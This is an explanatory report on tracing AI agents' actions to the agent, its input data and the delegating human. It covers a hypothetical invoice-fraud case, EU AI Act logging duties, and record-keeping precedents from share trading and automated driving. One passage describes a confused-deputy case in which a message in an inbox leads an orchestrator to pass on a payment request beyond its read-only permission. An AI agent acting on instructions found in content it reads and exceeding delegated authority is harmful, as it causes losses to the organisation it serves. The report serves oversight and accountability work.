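# Tracing AI agents' decisions to the agent, the data and the human authority behind them

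## What it means to trace an agent's decision

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that works on a task by choosing actions and taking them through software tools. A tool call is the agent's request that another system read, write or send something, or make a payment. Companies use agents to look things up, write code, watch for security problems and automate office work. They sometimes divide one task among several agents. An orchestrator then splits the task and hands the parts to sub-agents, which report back in messages.

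Tracing a decision means working back from an action to the agent that chose it, the information that agent had, and the person whose permission it was using. Here, a "decision" is any case where the agent took one action but could have taken another, whether or not it had awareness or intent.

Tracing an action is fairly easy in conventional software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents obtain permission to act, describes the usual case as a short chain: a change to a record leads back to a login session, and the session leads back to the user who logged in, all within one organisation. The chain is longer when several agents sit between the user and the record. Even if every agent presents a valid identity and keeps its own log, an investigator may be unable to trace the last action back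 to the request that started it.

A run is one execution of a task, from the request to the last action. A trace is the set of records from a run, linked by a shared trace identifier. A decision record is the log entry for one consequential choice, including the agent, its inputs, its authority and the result. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what later steps derived from it.

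### An invoice paid to the wrong account

A hypothetical company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. A finance manager, who is authorized to approve payments of up to EUR 50,000, tells the orchestrator to pay this week's supplier invoices that match a purchase order. The orchestrator has a document reader read the accounts inbox and a checker compare each invoice with its order. It then passes the matching invoices to a payment agent that can instruct the company's bank.

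One email in the inbox appears to come from a regular supplier and contains an invoice for EUR 48,200 and new bank details. The document reader extracts the amount, the order number and the new account number. The checker finds that the supplier, the goods and the amount match the order, but nobody configured it to compare account numbers. The payment agent pays the invoice, and three weeks later the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

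The payment went to the wrong account even though the amount was under the manager's limit, the credential was valid, and the bank did as instructed. An investigator needs to know which agent made the choice that sent it there, on what data, and under whose authority, because each answer leads to a different repair. If the document reader dropped a warning that the account was new, the company has to fix the reader. If the supplier file held the correct account and no agent consulted it, the fault is in the data that the agents used. If the manager's instruction never covered payments to new accounts, the company has to change what it lets the payment agent do.

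The bank interface's log would contain something like a time, the name of a service account, a payment instruction for EUR 48,200, an account number and the word "accepted". An ordinary application log like this shows an investigator what happened and when.

The log entry identifies the agent only if each agent has its own credentials. If all four log in through one service account, the entry could belong to any of them. Even with separate credentials, the entry identifies only the payment agent, which carried out the payment, and the mistake may have happened two steps earlier. The entry records the account number but not where it came from. The mail server may have a separate entry for the opening of the email, but only the closeness of the two times connects them. The valid credential in the log establishes who was calling (authentication), but the log does not show whether the caller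 was allowed to make this payment for this task (authorisation).

### Authority and information as two graphs

Surapani and colleagues define a principal as any party whose authority or accountability matters in a tool call, and they sort principals into five layers. Layer 0 is the human user, here the finance manager, from whom all authority further down should derive. Layer 1 is the operator, the company that configures the agents, gives them credentials and sets the rules. The operator can forbid things the manager asks for. Layer 2 is the orchestrator. Layer 3 contains the sub-agents, here the document reader, the checker and the payment agent. Layer 4 contains the tools, such as the inbox and the bank's payment interface.

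The layers describe authority, and Surapani and colleagues warn against reading them as a map of how data moves. They use a separate graph for each. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from a person to the agent that finally acts, and in a sound system each grant is no wider than the one before. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow.

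In the invoice example, authority runs from the manager, within the company's rules, to the orchestrator and then to the payment agent. The account number runs from an unknown sender to the inbox, then through the document reader and the other agents to the bank. The inbox belongs to both graphs because the document reader needs permission to read it and anyone can put text into it. The two paths meet at the payment call, so checking that call properly means asking both whether the payment agent had authority to pay and whether an outside email should have been able to determine the account.

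Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by seven elements, which they offer as a shared vocabulary and not as a formal model. Filled in for the payment, they show how far the bank interface's log gets:

| Element of the call | In the invoice run | In the bank interface's log? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Finance manager, company, orchestrator, payment agent | Only the last credential |
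| Operation | Make a payment | Yes |
| Target | The bank's payment interface | Yes |
| Arguments | EUR 48,200 and the new account number | Yes |
| Delegated scope | Invoices that match a purchase order, up to EUR 50,000 | No |
| Time and session | The time of the call and the run it belonged to | Only the time |
| Provenance | The account number came from the email | No |

In a similar case from the review, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read. Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The review's case is in one way easier than the invented one, because a payment plainly exceeds a permission to read.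 In the invented case, the finance manager did ask for payments, and the payment in question was below the limit. Only the account was wrong, and the instruction did not mention accounts. People tend to give agents a goal without stating the limits, so even a perfect copy of the instruction may not be enough to determine what it allowed.

### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues use the term attribution gap for calls that have valid credentials but that nobody can link to a task a human authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls without credentials, because they pass every formal check and look legitimate.

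The gap has fairly mundane causes. Agents that run at the same time write logs in different formats, sometimes in different organisations, and someone has to match the entries. The task and its limits have to reach the last agent, but the agents in between may shorten what they pass on. The orchestrator's message to the payment agent might read "pay these six invoices" and omit the manager, the purchase-order condition and the trace identifier. The logs also have to last until someone needs them. In the invoice case that is three weeks later, when one of the four logs may be gone.

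Whether the EUR 48,200 payment falls into the gap therefore depends on the records. If the trace identifier reached the bank call, an investigator can link the payment to the run that the manager started, and there is no gap. The investigator may still find that the manager never permitted a payment to a new account. The link lets people argue that question from facts but does not decide it. Delegation tokens, which are signed statements of who granted what to whom, can help keep the chain intact, but a signature proves only that the holder of a key made the grant, not that the manager meant this payment.

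### Traceability, explanation and accountability

Traceability covers what happened and who authorized it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports the outcome. The email influenced the payment, since the account number came from it, but it did not support the payment, because a message from an unverified sender is poor evidence that a supplier has changed banks. A trace that lists the email as an "input" without recording whether anything confirmed it would fail to distinguish influence from support.

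An explanation gives the reason the model treated that account number as valid. A trace can show that the number went from the email into the payment call, and which other documents the agents had read by then. Why the model did not flag the number depends on its internal computation, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the real causes. The company can fix a good deal without an explanation. For instance, it can have the checker compare account numbers with the supplier file.

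Accountability concerns who must answer for the loss. A trace supplies facts for that judgement, but contracts, job descriptions and the law decide it, and the supplier will still expect payment even if nobody can reconstruct the run. Organisations also disagree about who is responsible. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Asked who bears responsibility when an agent does something unintended, 28% named security or IT teams, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners. Another 9% said that several teams share it, and 15% were unsure. Only 6% named the person who had started the task, so responsibility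 in these organisations rarely just follows the delegation chain back to that person.

### How traceable deployed agents are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best public source on the agents on the market. This latest edition covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Ten provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six show summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use, and 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. For many of the products aimed at businesses, public documents don't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

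Outsiders such as a bank or a website have less information. Seven of the 30 agents have published stable identifiers and network addresses that let websites recognise them, while six identify themselves much like an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that websites can verify where they came from.

These counts probably understate what some products record, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, ran no experiments, and received substantive comments from developers on only four of the 30 entries. (MATS, a research programme, paid stipends to two of the researchers.) But a trace on a user's screen is not necessarily a record that someone can retrieve a year later. Staufer and colleagues also note that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, neither can fully see what the other contributed. Better documentation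 would not fix this. The company in the invoice example might hold every instruction it wrote for its four agents and still lack part of the trace.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, and 28% said their organisations could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all their environments. About 21% said their organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped to write it.

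Surapani and colleagues slightly change the meaning of the 28% when they cite it as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. But the 28% would also include an organisation that can trace a payment only as far as its payment agent, because the agent is a "system". The share that can trace actions to a person may well be smaller. On the other hand, the 28% counts only organisations that can trace actions in "all environments", and some of the remaining 72% can presumably do so in a few.

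In Baron's survey, 69% of respondents agreed that they can trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% agreed strongly, and 68% could not very clearly distinguish what agents had done from what humans had done. The way agents log in partly explains this: 43% reported shared or generic service accounts, 31% reported agents working under a human user's identity, and 36% reported agents with dedicated identities (respondents could give more than one answer). The 25% seems a fairer figure than the 69% to compare with Strata's 28%. Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem their surveys describe, which is a reason to discount the results somewhat. Respondents in both surveys also judged their own organisations, and were not asked to pick an action and try to trace it.

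That last point matters because organisations may overestimate their ability to explain AI decisions. FutureCIO (2026), a trade publication, reported on a survey from Sumsub, which sells identity verification. Blackbox Research collected the answers from 720 respondents in nine Asia-Pacific markets between April and June 2026. While 95% of respondents were confident that they could explain an AI decision, half of the organisations could reconstruct a decision pathway and 38% could run a tamper-proof audit trail. If the percentages share a base, at least 45% were confident that they could explain AI decisions but could not reconstruct the pathway.

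## What laws and regulators require to be recorded

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs of what their AI systems do, but not before December 2027, and only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act. Even for a high-risk system, a company could arguably meet the wording of the logging rules without recording which agent made a choice or which person authorised the task.

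### Who owes the duties, and from when

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. One company can be both, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. If the company in the invoice example built its four agents itself, it is both. If it bought them as a finished product, the vendor is the provider.

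The logging rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I), the new date is 2 August 2028. Both the technical standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were late. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, since it postpones only parts of the Act.

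Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that the exemption depends on the date of the first unit, so later copies of the same type and model share it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is hard to see how this will work for agents, because a vendor may replace the underlying model, rewrite the instructions and connect new tools several times a year, and the recital gives no threshold for a "significant" change.

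### What the logs must contain

Article 12 is a design rule. As it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log has to cover events that are relevant to any of these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
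- the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The standard is "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. For most systems, the provider has to work out from this which events to log.

Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which typically recognises people at a distance without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must at least log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These logs are fairly close to a decision record because they connect a result to its data and to named people. The Act doesn't require these fields for hiring, credit scoring or any other high-risk use.

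Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the system generates, if those logs are under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires of them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, an older copy, has the same wording, so the amendment did not change the deployer's duty.

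Six months would have been enough in the invoice example, where the real supplier asked about its money after three weeks, but it might not be enough for an error that only an annual audit uncovers. Six months is a minimum, and a provider whose customers often find errors later than that would struggle to argue that six months is appropriate.

The Act is much stricter about design documents, requiring providers to keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system reaches the market. Five years after a failure, an authority could therefore still read how the provider designed the system to work, but the log of what the system did during the failure may have been deleted.

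The instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Authorities can access a provider's logs on a reasoned request. None of the three logging articles requires logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs, but it less clearly protects the logs from the company's own staff.

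For some systems, the amendment also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Union's executive that supervises certain AI systems and models, order a company to retain all data and documents needed to check compliance. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would normally supervise an agent that a model developer sells on top of its own model, while national authorities would still supervise an outside customer using that agent. Such an order can stop a company from deleting a log, but it doesn't help if the system never recorded the event.

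### Is the invoice system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. The product must be covered by the laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, and must need a third-party conformity assessment. The system must be either that product or a safety component of it. Four agents in an accounts department don't meet these conditions. The amended Act also expressly excludes systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation from counting as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

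The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Osborne Clarke's copy contains no entry for processing invoices or paying suppliers. The closest entry is probably the one on evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, which exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The checker in the example compares an invoice with an order and does not evaluate anyone's credit.

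The system as described is therefore very likely not high-risk, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not apply to it at any date. The size of the payment and the number of agents make no difference. The list of high-risk uses is also unlikely to be extended to systems like this one. The European Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, and only where the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as for the uses already listed. A company's loss of EUR 48,200 is unlikely to meet that test.

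A modest change of use could bring the agents under Annex III, for example if the company had them decide which self-employed customers deserve credit or evaluate its clerks' performance. If the company had bought the agents as a general office product, the new purpose could also turn it from a deployer into a provider, with the provider's duties. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and a provider that relies on it must document its assessment before the system goes into use.

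### Does the Act require a record of each agent, or of the person who delegated?

If the company adapts the agents to a listed use, the logging duties apply. The Act regulates the "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. That definition fits each of the four agents and also all four together as a single system.

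If the four count as one system, the provider could argue that the log only has to record what entered and left the system, and not internal messages such as the one in which the document reader passed the account number to the checker. If they count as four systems, each needs its own log. Article 12 doesn't mention a shared trace identifier to connect the entries, so an investigator might have to match four compliant logs by time.

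There is a good argument for reading Article 12 more strictly, because it requires the log to cover events relevant to identifying risks, and a faulty handover between agents can create a risk. The provider would then have to record handovers wherever they could cause the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. This seems the better reading for a system in which agents pass each other the facts that decide the outcome, but the provider has to infer the duty from a general phrase. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe how the system can interact with external AI systems, but this again concerns the system's design rather than a particular run.

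The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes. Bodies that assess high-risk systems use these codes to state which technologies they are applying to assess, so the entry adds nothing to the logging duties.

The text contains even less about the person who delegated the task. Article 12 requires names only for the reviewers who verify a biometric match, so the officer who asked for the search need not appear. Deployers of any high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could comply with this staffing rule by appointing a head of accounts to oversee the agents, without any log showing that the finance manager started this run or what limits she set.

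The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has advised deployers on how to prove that the oversight is real. It considers an organisational chart insufficient and says the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the conditions for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A company that followed this advice would be much easier to investigate. But the advice goes beyond the text of Article 26, and it concerns the person who oversees the system, who may not be the person whose authority the agents used.

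*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and high-risk AI work together. These logs cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and that logs must show these too. This argument has some basis in Article 12, under which logs are assessed by what they make traceable. But the article does not mention roles or delegation, although it lists the required fields, including names, for biometric systems. A provider could therefore defend leaving delegation out of its logs, but recording it would be more cautious because a regulator could later adopt the stricter reading.

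### When an agent calls another provider's tool

Suppose the payment agent had asked an outside service whether the new account belonged to the supplier, and the service had wrongly answered yes. The company's log could show the question and the answer, but only the service's log could show which database the service had searched, or whether the answer was a guess generated by another AI model.

Articles 19 and 26 don't close this gap, because they require each company to keep only the logs under its control. The outside service has to keep its own logs under these articles only if it provides or deploys a high-risk system itself, and a simple account-checking service probably doesn't.

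Article 25(4) addresses the gap by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies tools, services, components or models for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the provider must build a system with adequate logs, it has good grounds to insist on a trace identifier in every call and on access to the supplier's records of those calls. The amendment added breaches of this article to the infringements that can lead to fines. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

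The article still leaves a good deal open:

- It does not name logs as something the agreement must cover.
- It gives rights to the provider, so a company that merely deploys a bought system depends on what its vendor negotiated.
- It exempts publicly available tools under free and open-source licences, other than general-purpose AI models.
- It assumes that the parties know each other beforehand. An agent that finds a new service in the middle of a run may use it before anyone has signed anything.

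A deployer that connects extra tools to a high-risk system can become the provider of the modified system and take over the duty to design its logging. This happens if the change is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. The original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary documentation. Deployers of agents could become providers this way quite easily, because an agent's usefulness depends largely on the tools its users connect.

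### The missing standard

Because Article 12 leaves the choice of events to providers, much depends on technical standards. Once a harmonised standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The international project on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, was still a draft in 2025. Its scope includes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model for the log entries.

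A draft standard creates no presumption of conformity with the Act, and neither does a finished international standard until the EU adopts and lists it. The European Parliament and Council cited the delay in standards as a reason for moving the dates, and they want the supporting measures in place in time for the new dates. Providers who design their logs before those measures are in place have to judge for themselves what is "appropriate".

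### Guidance that does mention agents

Regulators' guidance addresses agents more directly than the AI Act does, but it isn't binding. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, discusses agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, how to track their actions and decisions, and where a human should step in.

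The report creates no new legal duties, and existing rules on supervision and records still bind the firms. A firm that set out to "track actions and decisions" would record what the payment agent did, but FINRA does not prescribe fields linking the payment to the email or to the manager's instruction.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, which the organisation can tie to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also recommends that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves, and that organisations should clearly record the permissions people delegate to agents. It advises organisations to prioritise monitoring high-risk activities, such as financial transactions.

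If the company in the invoice example followed the Singapore framework, the payment agent would have its own identity and the log would record the finance manager's grant of authority. Both were missing from the bank interface's log, along with the origin of the account number, which would still need a separate provenance record. The framework is voluntary, but it fits the invoice system better than the binding AI Act does, because the Act's logging articles apply only to high-risk systems and the framework has no such limit.

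### The duties compared

The AI Act requirements in the table below apply only to high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028. The last column refers to the investigator's three questions: which agent acted, on what data, and under whose authority.

| Duty or guidance | Who owes it | Content of the record | For how long | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (binding) | Provider | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring | The system must be able to log over its lifetime | Potentially all three, since there are no general fields for agent, data source or delegating person |
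| AI Act, Article 12(3), remote biometric identification only (binding) | Provider | Times of use, reference database, matching input, people who verified the result | As above | Which agent acted, and who asked for the search |
| AI Act, Article 19 (binding) | Provider | Automatically generated logs under its control | An appropriate period, at least six months | Whatever the system did not log, and whatever another company holds |
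| AI Act, Article 26(6) (binding) | Deployer | Automatically generated logs under its control | An appropriate period, at least six months | Whatever the system did not log, and whatever another company holds |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) (binding) | Provider and its third-party supplier | A written agreement on information, access and help, not a record of runs | No period in the article | All three, unless the agreement covers logs |
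| AI Act, Article 18 (binding) | Provider | Technical documentation and other compliance documents | 10 years after the system reaches the market | All three for any particular run |
| FINRA's 2026 report (guidance) | US brokerage firms | Suggests tracking agents' actions and decisions | No period specific to agents | On what data and under whose authority, unless the firm adds them |
| Singapore's framework (guidance) | Organisations that deploy agents | Agent identities, delegations of authority, high-risk activities | No fixed period | Mainly where the data came from |

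## How share trading and automated driving already record who decided

Share trading and automated driving both have binding rules for recording whether a person or a machine was in charge. In the EU, investment firms have had to identify the person or algorithm behind their trades since January 2018. For cars, UN Regulation 157 requires a data storage system that records when an automated driving system takes or gives up control. These rules are more specific than the AI Act's logging duties, so they are useful precedents for a company that has to trace its agents' decisions.

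### Naming the person or algorithm behind a trade

An investment firm that trades shares or other financial instruments must report its transactions to a national regulator. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) lists each report's contents in 65 numbered fields. The European Commission wanted decision-makers identified because a person or algorithm that makes investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse, such as insider dealing.

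Field 57 identifies who decided to buy or sell the instrument. Field 59 identifies who decided how to carry out the trade, for example on which exchange or through which other firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers algorithmic trading, also distinguishes investment decision algorithms from order execution algorithms.

Each field holds one code. A person's code consists of a country code and usually a national identifier, such as a passport or tax number. For an algorithm, the firm assigns a code of up to 50 characters, which must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy. The firm must use that code consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

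The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, defines "algorithm" in its *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016) as any system that executes transactions without human intervention. An AI agent that trades without a person's approval would fit that definition.

Suppose a trader decides to buy 1,000 shares with the firm's own money, and a program chooses where and how to buy them. The report might contain the entries below. The identity codes come from ESMA's examples. The quantity and price come from FIA's *MIFID II Reporting Scenarios* (2017), a sample report by a trade association.

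| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 29, trading capacity | DEAL | The firm is trading on its own account |
| 30, quantity | 1000 | Number of shares |
| 33, price | 9.5 | Price per share |
| 57, investment decision | CA1112223334445555 | A trader, identified by a Canadian passport number |
| 58, branch supervising that person | GB | The trader's supervisors are in the United Kingdom |
| 59, execution | 4567EFZ | The firm's code for the program |
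| 60, branch supervising that person | (empty) | A program, not a person, executed the trade |

If a program had also chosen the shares, field 57 would hold a program's code and field 58 would be empty too. The four fields would then identify no human at the firm, and a regulator would have to ask the firm for a name. The firm should be able to answer, because the rules on algorithmic trading (under *General organisational requirements*) require its compliance staff to be in contact at all times with the people responsible for each algorithm. Compliance staff must also be able to operate the algorithm's "kill functionality", an emergency stop, or reach someone who can.

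### When several people or firms are involved

If several people made the investment decision, the firm has to name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The same applies to execution when people and algorithms both took part. ESMA leaves the choice of criteria to each firm, and FIA notes in its sample report that the entry in field 57 is open to each firm's interpretation when it trades on its own account. Two firms with identical arrangements could therefore name different decision-makers. Setting the criteria in advance at least makes it harder for a firm to pick a convenient name after a trade has gone wrong.

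Field 57 doesn't always show who made the choice. If a client asks for a trade and the firm only arranges it, the field stays empty. If the firm uses its own money to meet the same request, ESMA treats the decision as the firm's because the firm carries the risk, and the firm has to name one of its people in the field. In such cases the entry shows who is accountable more than what happened.

A report can also contain a short delegation chain. In one of ESMA's examples, a client has given a firm a discretionary mandate, which is permission to choose investments for him. The report identifies the client as the buyer and the firm as the decision-maker, and field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the decision. The report does not include the terms of the mandate, so a regulator cannot tell from the report whether the client had permitted the purchase.

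The rules also cover orders that pass from one firm to another. The first firm can leave the reporting to the receiving firm only if the receiving firm has agreed and the first firm sends certain details with the order, including the code of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The receiving firm checks the details for obvious errors or omissions and copies the code into its own report. If the order then goes to a third firm, the details must still refer to the first firm's client. Without an agreement, each firm reports its own transaction.

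This is a good model for agents. Under a rule like the one for orders, the payment agent in the invoice example would have to reject an instruction that left out the finance manager and her conditions.

### Following an order through its changes

Trading venues, such as stock exchanges, must keep a separate record of every order so they can give it to regulators, as the European Commission (2016) explained when it adopted Delegated Regulation 2017/580. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, publishes the version of the regulation the UK kept after leaving the EU. The order record contains the same two identity fields as the transaction report and also shows what happened to the order before any trade.

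The list of events has 13 standard codes, including ones for new orders, cancellations, rejections, and partial or complete trades. A venue may add its own codes. Each event has a time and a sequence number, so an investigator can put the events in order.

Some codes also distinguish people from machines. REMA means the venue's software changed an order automatically, and REMH means a member of the venue's staff changed it. An investigator can see at which step a person intervened, which the two identity fields alone would not show.

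### Have the trading rules changed?

The identity fields appear to be the same as in 2018. Better Regulation, a legal database, lists no known changes to the article behind field 59, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, since the rules took effect. ESMA consulted on amending both regulations but proposed no amendments in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), preferring to review several overlapping reporting regimes together.

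That review led to ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), which recommends a single framework in which firms report each transaction once. ESMA has not yet decided which data the new reports will contain. In the meantime, it wants supervisors to give low priority to some optional fields that they don't use or can get elsewhere. These do not include fields 57 and 59. Firms will still have to keep their records for five years, whereas the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months.

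### The invoice payment in trading fields

Suppose the company in the invoice example had to fill in the two trading fields for its payment of EUR 48,200. The execution field would be fairly easy, because the payment agent sent the instruction to the bank. For the decision field, the company would have to choose one of at least four candidates:

| Possible entry in the decision field | Part in the payment | Why the entry would mislead |
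|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Told the orchestrator to pay invoices that matched an order | She did not choose the account |
| Document reader | Took the new account number from the email | It did not decide whether to pay |
| Checker | Found that the supplier, goods and amount matched | Nobody had configured it to compare accounts |
| Orchestrator | Passed the invoice to the payment agent | It relied on the other agents' results |

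The company could defend any of these entries, and setting the criteria in advance would only make its choice consistent. If its rule was to name the person who started the task, every payment would appear under the finance manager's name, and an investigator could not tell from the entries which agent to repair.

The two fields are too few because different agents handled different parts of the decision to pay. The mistake was accepting a new account number without checking it, and arguably no agent ever treated that as a decision to be made.

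Adding a field for each agent would show who took part, but the record would still leave out the manager's conditions and the email that the account number came from. The trading fields work better for trades because the buyer, instrument and price describe most of what the firm decided. An invoice payment can have the right supplier, goods and amount and still go to a thief's account.

### Recording who was driving

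UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive the vehicle under certain conditions. Its data storage system for automated driving records changes of control, such as when the lane-keeping system is activated, is deactivated or requests that the driver take over.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) gives two purposes for data from such storage systems: monitoring the safety of automated vehicles and investigating incidents. If a car hit a barrier while the automated system was active and had not asked the driver to take over, investigators would look first at the system. If the driver had taken control ten seconds before the crash, they would look first at the driver. These entries would not explain why the system or the driver failed to avoid the barrier.

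An insurer would presumably want the same entries when deciding whether the driver or the manufacturer should bear a loss, although settling insurance claims is not one of the two purposes. OICA, the international carmakers' association, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation had no harmonised requirements on the availability, access and retrieval of the data. An insurer or investigator might therefore get the data in one country and not in another. Some countries also wanted cars to store more than the regulation required, such as the vehicle's location.

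The UN has continued to work on these rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May 2026 status report from the UN group that develops proposals for this storage system and for event data recorders.

An event data recorder is a different device that stores technical data about a crash. The EU rules for it, published on EUR-Lex, deal with access and protection more directly, requiring manufacturers to protect the data against manipulation, make it available through a standard interface and allow it to be anonymised.

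Some recorders save detailed data only when something triggers them, and choosing the trigger can be difficult. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations, argue that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in heavy vehicles and too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle must store for several months. They prefer a trigger tied more closely to a collision. Manufacturers have an interest in recording less, but false alarms are a real problem because they can use up storage.

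A company might similarly save detailed agent records only when a run fails, because full records of every run take up space. This would not have worked in the invoice example, where the bank accepted the payment, no agent reported an error, and nobody knew anything was wrong for three weeks. It would be better to save detailed records whenever an agent takes a risky action, such as paying an account that the company has never used before.

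### What carries over to agents

Several of the trading rules would work for agents with little change. A company can give each agent a code it never reuses, and require every handover to include the name of the person who started the task. It can also number the events in a run and mark the steps where a person intervened.

Comparing independent records would help too. Investment firms must regularly check their own trading records against what the regulator received. For many derivatives, both parties report the contract, and regulators look for differences between the reports. Matching the reports is expensive, so ESMA wants to make financial firms responsible for reporting both sides of their contracts with any non-financial company, as they already are for companies below a certain threshold. But it rejected moving to a single report for every contract, because regulators would lose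 an independent source. The company in the invoice example could compare its payment agent's log with the bank's list of payments. This would reveal payments missing from the agent's log, but not the wrong account number, which would be the same in both.

The rules are harder to apply to agents created during a run. A trading firm assigns a code to an algorithm whose program or strategy it can identify, but an orchestrator may create a sub-agent, write its instructions in ordinary language and shut it down a minute later. The system can automatically generate a unique code for that sub-agent, but the code is of little use unless someone also keeps the instructions.

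The driving record depends on a clear boundary between the driver and the system, but authority over an AI agent's task can be shared. When the orchestrator hands over a task, the finance manager's limits still apply, the orchestrator may still be able to cancel the task, and several sub-agents may be working at once. Several parties may therefore be in control at the same moment.

A fixed list of events also covers only part of what agents do. It suits tool calls, because software can label distinct operations such as reading a file or making a payment. It works less well for messages between agents. If the document reader leaves a warning out of its summary, a code for "message sent" would be accurate but would not reveal the omission. An investigator would need to compare the message with the original email.

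Finally, trading firms have to use a common format, and a regulator can check that they do. The company in the example can impose a format on its own four agents, but it has little power over an outside service that one of them calls. A bank could partly fill this gap by refusing payment instructions that lack an agent code and a run identifier, and an insurer could make similar demands in its policy terms. The bank would still see only the final instruction, and the mistake in the invoice example happened earlier.

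## Recording which agent acted and under whose authority

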